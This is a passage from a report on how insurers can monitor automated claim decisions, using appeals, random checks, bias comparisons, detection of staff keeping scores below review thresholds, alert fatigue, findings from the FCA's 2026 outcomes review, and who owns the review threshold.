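Complaints identify mistakes that every internal check missed, but they arrive late and from a minority of customers. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal. A fall in complaints may mean that decisions have improved or that customers have given up. As in the nH Predict case, the share of appeals that succeed does not show the error rate among people who did not appeal.

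Reading complaints is more useful than counting them. For each complaint that succeeds, the insurer can check whether a trigger sent the original claim to a person. If one did, the reviewer missed something. Otherwise, the insurer may need a new trigger.

Internal appeals can repeat the original mistake. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but he would almost certainly have needed a test to prove one. Seven months after he had taken the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary. In Cigna's internal figures, the second doctor's decision would have counted as evidence that the first was right. Insurers should therefore have someone outside the company decide a small sample of the appeals they have rejected.

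### Results for different customers

An average can hide poor results for one group, as it did for HMRC's claimants in Northern Ireland. According to Mondaq (2026), the ICO expects organisations that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly and to review the decisions for bias every month. Insurers could compare how often each group gets a review, how long it waits and how often the insurer corrects a mistake.

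The comparison should use the final decisions as well as the software's proposals. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people partly overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, so an insurer could buy unbiased software and still treat customers unequally.

Error rates are hard to estimate for small groups of customers. If an insurer checks 20 claims from bereaved customers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 14%, so the insurer should not conclude that it is handling these claims well. It can combine several months of results or check a larger share of these customers' claims.

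### Steering cases below the threshold

People who know a threshold can avoid it, as the claims examiners who settled at $24,999 did. They can avoid triggers based on harm too. A handler who is behind with the queue might record a broken boiler as "plumbing" instead of "heating", or grade the harm as medium. A software supplier could adjust its model and, perhaps without meaning to, reduce the number of cases that reach the cut-off.

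The insurer can check whether staff are keeping claims just below the trigger by comparing scores from before and after it takes effect. Suppose reviews begin at a score of 20 points. In the month before the trigger starts, 75 claims score between 15 and 20 and another 70 score between 20 and 25. In the following month, the figures are 115 and 30. The total is the same, but 40 claims seem to have moved to just below 20. There may be an innocent explanation, so the next step is to read a sample of claims that scored 15 to 20 and see who changed what. The system should log every change to a category or harm grade so that this is possible. If staff are avoiding reviews because they have no time to do them, discipline alone won't help.

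### Too many alerts

If a trigger fires too often, reviewers learn to ignore it. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid. Suppose a trigger sends 1,000 claims a month to reviewers and five of those decisions are wrong. A reviewer who handles 40 claims a day will see a wrong decision about once a week, and may have stopped checking for errors by the time one appears.

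The insurer can use the review formula to compare the harm each trigger avoids with the burden of its reviews. At a 0.5% error rate, reviewing even a heating refusal avoids only 7 points of harm, against a burden of 20 points. The insurer could narrow that trigger, for instance to customers who say they have no other heater, and move the other heating refusals into the random checks. It should be slower to relax a trigger where one mistake could cut off someone's medical equipment. In those cases, it may be better to rotate staff and plant more test cases so that reviewers regularly see a real problem.

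### What the FCA found in 2026

Firms the FCA regulates already have to monitor what happens to their customers. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), published on 27 July, draws on board reports, information requests and a survey of 56 firms. Several of its findings apply closely to automated decisions, although it covers all kinds of financial firms and is not specifically about such decisions.

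Many firms had set thresholds but could not clearly explain why a result on one side was good and a result on the other was bad. Some measured their own activity, such as the share of reviews they had completed, instead of customers' outcomes. Cigna's doctors would have scored very well on the share of reviews completed. Other firms relied on lagging indicators, which show harm only after it has happened.

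Firms also tended to agree on a remedy without testing whether it worked. One found that customers were making repeated contact and waiting for verification, so it planned staff training and clearer responsibilities. Later evidence showed that it was still passing customers from one agent to another. Another firm combined all its vulnerable customers into a single figure because it had too few to divide further, but good results for people with low savings could then hide a problem for bereaved customers.

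One of the better examples used a trigger that measures harm much as a claims trigger should. A firm selling high-risk investments compared each customer's total deposits with their declared income, and an employee reviewed each case above a set level. Whether a £5,000 deposit led to a review could therefore depend on the customer's income. The firm closed the accounts of people who were borrowing to trade, and checked on the welfare of some who made frequent deposits.

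Another firm introduced a chat service in its app, which cut the average wait for a first response from 22 hours to under two minutes. Software also looked for keywords that might indicate vulnerability and moved customers who used them up the queue. Waiting times don't measure how many vulnerable customers used none of the keywords.

Some firms that found a bad outcome through their checks on staff reopened the case, corrected it, told the customer and coached the employee. An insurer should do the same with every mistake its random checks uncover. The FCA does not say how many of the 56 firms followed each practice, so its review is more useful for finding ideas than for measuring how common the problems are.

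### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rarely overturn anything and miss planted mistakes | Too little time or evidence, or pressure to be quick | Cut caseloads, show the original evidence, stop ranking staff by speed |
| Reviewers rarely overturn anything but catch planted mistakes | The software is accurate on these cases | Narrow the trigger unless the possible harm is grave, and keep sampling |
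| Reviewers overturn many decisions, including planted correct ones | Unclear standards | Rewrite the guidance and have two people decide some of the same claims |
| Random checks find mistakes in unreviewed claims | The threshold is too high, or no trigger covers this kind of case | Lower the threshold or add a trigger, then find the other customers affected |
| Outsiders reverse appeals that the insurer rejected | Appeal staff repeat the first decision | Have them decide before they see it |
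| One group of customers gets more wrong decisions | Incomplete data, or reviewers' own preferences | Compare results before and after review to see where the gap begins |
| Scores bunch just below the cut-off | Staff or a supplier are avoiding reviews | Check those claims, log changes and add reviewers if the queue is the reason |
| Alerts rise and the time spent on each falls | A trigger fires too often on harmless cases | Tie it to a specific harm |

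The same problem can have more than one cause, so the insurer should try a fix on some claims first and then repeat the check that revealed the problem.

### Who should own the threshold

One named senior person should be responsible for the threshold. As with the harm grades, that person should not also be responsible for the cost of reviews. In the FCA's stronger examples, firms named the senior people responsible and had internal audit review their work. The ICO made a similar suggestion when it asked for evidence on AI agents in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it proposed that firms register each agent to an owner and said that approval thresholds should be proportionate to the risk.

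At an insurer, the owner might be the head of customer outcomes. The claims manager would run the review team, and internal audit would plant the test cases and draw the random samples, so that nobody checks their own work. The owner would reconsider the threshold at least once a year and after every significant change to the software, and would record the reason for any change to the threshold. Those records would help the insurer answer questions from the FCA, or from American examiners using the NAIC's pilot tool.

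An owner without a set budget could make the opposite mistake and send reviewers more claims than they can read. The insurer should therefore agree in advance how many reviews it will pay for. If the owner believes customers need more, the board should decide, using the results of the random checks.
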